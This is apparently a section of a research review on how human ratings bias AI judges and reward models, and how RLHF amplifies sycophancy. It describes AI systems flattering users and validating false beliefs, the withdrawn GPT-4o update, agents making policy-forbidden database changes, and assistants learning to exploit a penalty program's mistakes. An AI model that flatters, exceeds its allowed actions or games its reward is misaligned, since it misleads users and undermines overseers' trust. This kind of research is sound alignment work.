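Participants' immediate ratings of the chatbots barely differed, although one chatbot led to much worse decisions. For that chatbot, there was no significant correlation between a participant's immediate rating and the real value of their decision. Participants lowered these ratings after learning one relevant fact, so the first ratings were wrong by their own informed judgment.

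During training, the language model playing the shopper had made the same kind of mistake as the participants. Neither could see the product table, so both gave high ratings to false claims.

People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating could not reflect a good product they had missed. A chatbot that talked people out of sensible purchases might therefore still get good ratings in hindsight.

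The researchers took the participants' results from a table of product features, so they knew the results were correct. Most advice has no such table, so a simulator would have to predict what happens. If it wrongly treats an overdose as safe, the simulated patient will recover, and a rater who sees this will approve the dangerous answer. Liang and colleagues argue that such an error gives the chatbot no reason to mislead, because the chatbot's words cannot change the simulated result, but the rater would still be relying on a wrong prediction.

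Even a real outcome can be a poor guide to whether a piece of advice was good. A patient may react badly to the correct dose or survive an incorrect one. Averaging over many patients, real or simulated, reduces the effect of luck, as long as any simulator used gets the frequencies about right. Simulation is least reliable for consequences that nobody has anticipated or that depend on a long chain of events. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the problem with long chains and suggest that such cases will need more adaptive simulations.

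### Outcome checks on customer-service agents

Outcomes are easier to observe when an AI agent acts inside a computer system. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 conversations from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline and shop customers. The agents can change a database, and a written policy states which changes they may make. In one conversation, the agent cancelled a booking at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it, and the conversation ended politely. An outcome check failed the agent because the final database did not match the correct one, but the judge read the conversation and passed the agent.

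The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the outcome check on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 92% of the conversations that failed the outcome check.

To find out which was right, Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 conversations without seeing any automatic verdicts. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing data, then met to settle their disagreements. The table shows how often each method matched the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations. The last row shows the score for a rule that approves every conversation.

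| Method | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about changing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | 82% | 65% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 74% | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 58% | 46% | 56% |
| Approve everything | 57% | 69% | 56% |

The annotators found 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11, with or without the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger 2026 model, passed 6 without the policy and none with it. But with the policy, it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct, compared with 11 without it.

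A much simpler rule also caught all 11. It compared whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one. No judge was significantly better than this rule at recognising correctly handled requests or right decisions about data. However, someone must specify in advance which requests should lead to a change, and the rule can't detect when the agent changes the wrong thing.

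The outcome check was the best method on two of the three questions, but it wrongly failed 9 of the 55 fully correct conversations. It also doesn't cover how the agent reached the final state. Im cites another study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the changes broke the policy even though the database ended up correct. For example, an agent might skip a required eligibility check for a customer who happens to be eligible.

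The annotators had the most trouble with the policy question. Although they had the same policy document, their first labels agreed on only 65% of conversations (kappa 0.317). They met to clarify the rule and decided to judge only the final state, so that an agent that corrected its own mistake would still count as compliant. They then relabelled the conversations separately. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa fell slightly, to 0.306, because both annotators now marked more conversations as compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

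The written policy therefore did not clearly settle whether an agent had followed it. Annotators had to decide what "followed" means when an agent breaks a rule and then repairs the damage. No automatic method matched their final policy labels more often than approving everything would have. Because those labels were so uncertain, Im does not rank the methods on this question.

The labels for the other two questions are more reliable, although the annotators were the study's author and a colleague at the same company. The results also cover only two kinds of customer service and agents from one family of models.

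### What outcomes can settle

In the airline example, the database shows that the agent cancelled the booking, but whether cancelling was wrong depends on the airline's policy, and the customer may have been delighted. Judging a verified outcome always requires a goal, and in many comparisons people disagree about the goal.

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether to leave her job to care for her father, who has dementia. Answer A encourages her to leave, saying that she will qualify for a carer's payment, that her father will be calmer at home, and that she will never regret the time with him. Answer B advises her to keep the job, suggests a day centre, and says that most people who leave work to care for someone find it hard to return.

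Some of this can be checked today, because the rules for the carer's payment are public and surveys may show how many carers return to work. A rater who prefers A because of the payment is wrong if the carer does not qualify, and the judge is equally wrong to prefer B if B's claim about returning to work is false.

The promised effects take longer to check. If the woman follows A, she can later report whether her father is calmer, but nobody will know how he would have done at the day centre. A study could randomly assign many families to different kinds of support and compare the average outcomes. That would show which answer's prediction is more accurate in general, though perhaps not for this father.

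Regret can also be observed, but it is harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues' shoppers could decide within minutes whether to return a television, but the woman would have to judge her decision a year later, having experienced only one of the two options. She might come to accept whatever she chose, or regret a sensible decision because her father died soon afterwards. If she kept talking to the assistant, it could also influence how she saw the decision. Her answer is still evidence, especially if many people who received the same advice regret it for the same reason.

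Other parts of the comparison have no outcome to check. No follow-up will show how much a daughter owes her father, how to weigh his comfort against her career, or whether an assistant should recommend a choice or just set out the options. Even if a randomised study found that home care made fathers calmer but left their daughters with less money, people who accepted both results could still disagree about which answer is better.

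Before scoring a disagreement, a researcher can separate the facts and predictions from the weight given to each consideration. If the judge prefers B because A is wrong about the payment, the researcher can confirm the error by checking the payment rules. If the judge and the raters accept the same facts and predictions but give the daughter's career different weight, verified outcomes can't show that either side is wrong.

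## Whether training on ratings copies the raters' mistakes

Answer keys and observed outcomes cover only some of the questions people ask an AI assistant. For the rest, developers rely on ratings, which can affect a judge or reward model in three ways.

A developer may test several judges against human raters and keep the one that agrees with them most. This doesn't change the judges or add to their errors, but it can favour a judge that makes the same mistakes as the raters over a more accurate one.

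Fine-tuning on ratings changes the model itself, so a judge or reward model can acquire tendencies it did not have before, including ones that nobody has noticed in the ratings.

Developers can also give a judge written principles, such as "prefer the answer with the correct dose, whatever its tone". The judge may misread the principle or not know the dose, but these errors don't come from the raters. Ratings can still affect the judge indirectly, because many models used as judges have already been trained on human preferences. Constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback according to written principles, still used an initial phase of RLHF, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A developer who keeps rewriting the principles until the judge's verdicts match a set of ratings is again selecting for agreement with those ratings.

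### Random and systematic errors in training

Suppose a share p of raters would prefer answer B to answer A if they made no mistakes, and each rating then has a probability e of flipping by accident. The share of ratings that favour B becomes

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

This share exceeds one half by (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so the majority of ratings still favours the same answer as long as e is below one half. If p is 80% and e is 20%, 68% of the ratings favour B. The score gap that a reward model learns from them shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but B still scores higher. The main drawback is that a developer needs more ratings to detect the majority equally reliably. When raters are almost evenly divided, flipping 20% of the ratings means the developer needs about 2.8 times as many.

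Suppose that raters' errors all favour A. Without these errors, 80% of raters would prefer B, but A's confident tone misleads 40% of them into choosing A. Only 48% of the ratings then favour B, so the reward model scores A higher by 0.08. Collecting more ratings would only make that result more certain. If p is the share of raters who would prefer B without the errors, the reward model ranks A above B when more than 1 − 1/(2p) of them are misled, which is 37.5% in this case.

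Accidental errors can also bias a reward model if they affect one quality more than another. For example, raters may often miss a wrong dose but hardly ever miss a friendly tone. A reward model trained on their ratings will give accuracy too little weight relative to friendliness. It may score a friendly answer with the wrong dose above a curt answer with the right one, even if every rater who noticed the error would have chosen the curt answer.

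### How training enlarges a small bias

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out what happens when developers train an assistant against a reward model that slightly favors flattery. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

RLHF usually balances two aims. It raises the assistant's expected reward, and it limits how far the answers move from those the assistant gave before. A number β, the optimisation strength, sets the balance, with higher values putting more weight on reward. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer y to

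new probability = old probability × e^(βr(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the answer's reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues prove that the share of agreeing answers then changes by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where A is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. The covariance is calculated over the assistant's answers before training. It is positive if the agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the corrections, and in that case training makes the assistant more sycophantic. When β is small, the condition is simply that agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

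Suppose 55% of raters prefer a flattering falsehood to a correction. The reward model learns to score the falsehood higher by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. Before training, the assistant gives the flattering answer 30% of the time. Training at an optimisation strength of 10 multiplies the odds of that answer by e^2.0, or about 7.4, which raises its share to about 76%. The table compares this with the result if only 45% of raters had preferred the falsehood.

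| Optimisation strength | Share of flattering answers if 55% of raters prefer them | Share if 45% prefer them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 1% |

A ten-percentage-point difference among the raters therefore becomes a difference of about 71 points in the assistant's answers. The example assumes that all flattering answers share one score and all corrections share another.

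Developers can also use a reward model without further training by having the assistant write N answers and returning the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for this method, called best-of-N. In the example, the flattering answer scores highest whenever it appears, so with ten answers the user receives it 97% of the time, even if its reward is only slightly higher.

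Training has less flattery to amplify if the assistant rarely flatters beforehand. Shapira and colleagues say that the amplification effectively disappears when the assistant is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes. This is true only if the optimisation is not too strong. If the flattering answer starts with a probability of 1%, an optimisation strength of 10 raises it to 7%, and a strength of 20 raises it to 36%.

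Strong optimisation can also reverse the change, because it favours the highest-scoring answers even if answers of that kind score poorly on average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correction in 20 scores 10 and the others score 0. Corrections average 0.5, so weak optimisation increases agreement, but stronger optimisation favours the rare correction that scores 10.

### Which biases in the ratings cause this

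Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. For each pair of one agreeing answer and one correction, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs. When the reward model's formula can describe the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than corrections if and only if the average log-odds is positive.

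A reward model can score corrections higher on average even when raters lean towards agreement in most pairs, because the strength of their preferences also matters. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine-tenths of the pairs, but prefer the correction by 99 to 1 in the remaining tenth, where the falsehood is outrageous. The average log-odds in favour of agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the reward model favours corrections on average.

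Real preferences rarely fit the formula exactly. For preferences that don't, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that applies only when the raters' bias is large compared with the reward model's average error. If all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.20 guarantees a reward gap only when the model predicts these probabilities to within 1.8 percentage points on average. A less accurate reward model could still favour agreement, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

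Balancing the topics in the data does not remove raters' bias towards answers that agree with the user. Raters with this bias will reward an answer for supporting a policy when the user favours it and for opposing the policy when the user is against it, so the reward model learns to score agreement highly in both cases.

People who rate replies to their own questions may be especially prone to this bias, since they are likely to share any misconception in the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. It fits the behavior of Chatbot Arena visitors, who also rate replies to their own questions and strongly prefer replies that agree with invalid moral claims.

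### What the experiments add

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They used factual questions that included a hint of the user's belief, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In another version, the user challenged the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

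The three reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and favoured the corrections on the rest. The rate was similar for all three, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

The researchers then used best-of-N on answers from a different assistant. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. This matches the theory's prediction and shows that the pattern carries over from one assistant's answers to another's. They also found that a version of this assistant trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic.

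These results are stronger evidence that reward models affect behaviour than that raters' mistakes affect reward models. Shapira and colleagues started with finished reward models and did not measure the bias in the ratings behind them. The two sets of answers may also have differed in style, because the model wrote them under different instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured an encouraging tone rather than agreement itself. Some prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy. One asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a misconception.

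### The argument that a capable model can see past bad labels

The calculations above assume that a reward model learns whatever pattern the ratings contain. But a language model has already learned a great deal about medicine, and about what people mean by a good answer, before it is trained on any ratings. Training on the ratings may select which of its existing concepts it uses, without teaching it the raters' mistakes.

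Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested this idea by using a small model as a stand-in for fallible human supervisors. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to find its best possible performance, and measured

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

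If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied every one of the supervisor's labels would also be 60% accurate, so it would recover none of the gap.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, a student from the GPT-4 family with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. The students still copied some mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and when the difference in ability was large, their accuracy often rose early in training and then fell.

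Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer, the task closest to this report's subject. The "correct" labels for this task were themselves human preferences. The experiment therefore tested whether a student could recover people's ratings from a small model's imitation of them, not whether it could correct people's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while keeping the number of wrong labels the same, and ran related tests in which the student could copy the supervisor easily:

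| Wrong labels | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| Random flips | Mostly the correct rule, given enough data |
| A smaller model's own mistakes | The correct rule at first, then some of the mistakes |
| Flips on the longest questions | The mistakes, much sooner |
| Mistakes the student could reproduce from a subset of its own features | Little more than the supervisor knew |
| The supervisor's label, stated in the question | Almost nothing else (0.2% of the gap recovered, compared with about 20% normally) |

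A rater's preference for confident or flattering answers resembles the flips on long questions, because an obvious feature of the text predicts the error, which makes it easy for a reward model to learn. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, which supports the optimistic argument. But Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human supervisors. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing may be much better at predicting people's mistakes than those of a small model.

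Later work helps explain these gains. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that a student that is 60% accurate can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that is 70% accurate because the two have different knowledge. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) finds that the student's gain grows with its disagreement with the supervisor. A reward model that already shares the raters' misconceptions would therefore correct fewer of their mistakes.

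### Misleading features and changing data

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied labels from a supervisor that relies on a misleading feature. Their example is telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, and most photographs of camels show them in deserts, so a weak model may rely partly on the background. The exceptions, such as a cow on sand, form a minority group.

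A proof in a simplified statistical model shows that a strong student with enough labelled examples always improves on its supervisor if exceptions are equally common in the supervisor's training data and the student's. If the two rates differ, the student may fail to improve however much data it has, and the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. Tests on image collections supported these results. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident improved its performance, especially when the rates differed widely.

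For ratings, the misleading feature could be a confident tone. Suppose confident answers are usually right when a developer collects the ratings, so raters who trust them do fairly well. Training then makes the assistant sound confident more often, including when it is wrong. This increase in confident wrong answers is the kind of mismatch that weakened the students in this study. *Trust Functions* (2026) also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilise a student's learning when the data change.

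### Learning without human labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for the optimistic argument. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, uses no human labels. It searches for labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that the model can infer each one from all the others. It also enforces simple logical rules, such as that A and B cannot each be better than the other. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these labels.

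This worked as well as training on gold labels for mathematics problems and common misconceptions, and substantially better than training on crowd labels for a collection of comparisons called Alpaca. However, the Alpaca training data had one crowd label per comparison, while the gold labels for the test were majority votes of four people, so some of the advantage may come from avoiding random error. If all four people had preferred a flattering answer, that preference would have counted as correct in the test.

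The researchers also trained a reward model this way from Claude 4 Sonnet and used it to train an assistant. A reward model from Claude 4 Opus scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels. The assistant scored better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Because these scores came from another reward model, they don't show whether the assistant avoided the errors that reward models tend to share.

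*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for moral judgments. A reward model trained on labels from the same method reached 71% to 75% accuracy, close to that of a model trained on human labels.

The method can only bring out concepts the model already has. In a test with an invented person who preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that preference. A model may be able to give the correct dose of a drug without any help from raters, but it can't predict how bluntly a particular user wants to hear bad news. Removing human labels also doesn't correct misconceptions the model picked up during its earlier training.

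These studies suggest that a capable model can correct raters' random errors, and some errors that are hard to imitate, if it has already learned the right answer. They give much less reason to expect it to correct raters' consistent preference for confident or flattering answers.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

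OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably increased the sycophancy, because it sometimes favours agreeable replies.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update against the existing version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's automatic tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of its tests for deciding on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called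 this the wrong decision.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage, user feedback and other signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when comparison tests looked good, and give more weight to expert testers' impressions.

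The episode is good evidence that user approval can hide a fault. The comparison tests could not independently check the thumbs-up signal because they also measured whether users liked the replies, partly through the same thumbs-up ratings. The episode is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal caused the fault, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of these changes.

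OpenAI's written principles, called the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI taught its models to apply them partly through user ratings.

User feedback also differs from paid rating, so the episode is weaker evidence about crowd raters. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, follow no rating instructions and decide when to click. Paid raters usually judge replies to someone else and follow guidelines, and a developer can check their work. The researchers who criticised the Wen study in ICLR Blogposts make the same distinction. They accept that training on user feedback has taught deployed systems to mislead people, but doubt that this shows how strongly ordinary training on paid annotators' feedback has the same effect.

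### Replacing crowd labels with expert labels

Hindsight feedback changes what raters know before they rate. Developers can also try to repair the ratings they already have.

The most direct repair is to have experts relabel some of the items. In the earlier example, 55% of the crowd preferred the flattering falsehood. If only 5% of experts would choose it, and the developer replaces a random share f of the crowd's votes with expert votes, support for the falsehood falls to 0.55 − 0.50f. Replacing just over 10% of the votes therefore puts the correction ahead. Replacing 20% reduces support for the falsehood to 45%, and at an optimisation strength of 10 the assistant then gives the flattering answer 5% of the time instead of 76%. If 70% of the crowd had preferred the falsehood, the developer would have to replace about 31% of the votes to put the correction ahead.

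The expert labels need to cover the items on which the crowd is biased. A developer who sends experts only the items that raters disagreed on will miss those on which most raters made the same mistake. Expert relabelling also works best for questions of fact, since on matters of taste it may only replace the crowd's preferences with a professional convention.

### Removing or reversing disputed labels

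A cheaper remedy is to have a judge find and remove suspicious labels. Nahum and colleagues did this with their group of language models, on the training data for the four datasets in which they had found labelling errors. They tried removing the labels that the models confidently contradicted, and also switching them to the models' answer. These changes improved the performance of smaller models trained on the data by up to 4%.

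Switching only the labels that the models contradicted with more than 95% confidence corrects at least two labels for every one it makes wrong, but switching every disputed label would have made three of the four datasets worse. The table is calculated from the counts of disputes and errors, on the assumption that the undisputed labels are correct.

| Dataset | Original labels that were wrong | Wrong labels after switching every disputed one |
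|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| BEGIN | 21.2% | 13.2% |
| VitaminC | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| PAWS | 6.2% | 16.3% |

Removing disputed labels does less damage than switching them wrongly, but it leaves every error that the rater and the judge share. In the earlier example of 100 items, the rater was wrong on 20, and the judge was also wrong on 8 of those. Dropping the 14 disputed items reduces the share of wrong labels from 20% to 9%, since 8 of the remaining 86 are wrong. It also discards the 12 items on which the judge was right and the rater wrong. With corrected labels, these would have been the best examples for teaching a reward model to resist whatever misled the rater.

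*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) suggests that a developer could trust the strong model on items it can already answer correctly and use human labels for the rest. This works if the model can identify those items. But the preference model behind Claude 2 scored some persuasive falsehoods above corrections, so a model's preference for an answer doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

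### When relabelling installs the judge's errors

A developer might go further and have a judge relabel everything. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or model supervision, which would avoid the annotators' biases. They did not test this replacement, and it has its own risk.

Suppose that crowd labels are wrong 20% of the time at random, while a judge is wrong only 10% of the time, because it picks the wrong answer whenever that answer is much longer. With enough crowd labels, the random errors average out and the reward model learns to prefer correct answers. If the judge relabels the data, the number of wrong labels halves, but the reward model learns to prefer the longer answer on those pairs even though it is wrong.

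Measuring the new reward model's agreement with the same judge would hide the problem, since the two would agree almost perfectly. Testing it against the original crowd's ratings would be little better, because the developer has already decided that those ratings are unreliable. The test needs items with expert labels or verified answers that came from neither the crowd nor the judge, and it should include pairs in which the longer, more confident or more flattering answer is wrong.

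### Correcting for a bias that is already known

If a developer knows how often a feature misleads raters, they can calculate what the ratings would have been without its effect. In the earlier example, a confident tone misled 40% of the raters who would otherwise have preferred B, leaving 48% in favour of B. Dividing 48% by 0.6 recovers the original 80%.

The calculation is accurate only if the 40% estimate is. If no one was misled and the crowd was almost evenly divided, the same correction would wrongly show a large majority for B. The developer therefore has to estimate the rate from similar items with gold labels, which may not exist for matters of taste.

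Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of the ratings. They subtract a penalty, λ, from every answer that agrees with a user's false belief, and choose the smallest penalty that keeps the assistant from becoming more sycophantic than it was before training:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) for agreeing answers and for corrections. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.20, which cancels the gap that the raters created. The flattering answer then stays at its initial 30% after training instead of rising to 76%.

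Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the result of ordinary training the least. They didn't train an assistant with it, but they cite an earlier study in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

The penalty requires a program that can recognise a false belief and an answer that endorses it. If the program mistakes a true belief for a false one, it penalises the assistant for correctly agreeing. This could happen often, since some of the agreement that raters prefer is with valid claims. Shapira and colleagues also warn that training may exploit the program's mistakes. An assistant could learn to support a false belief by choosing which facts to present, without saying that the user is right. If the program is a language-model judge, its errors help determine which answers the assistant learns to give.
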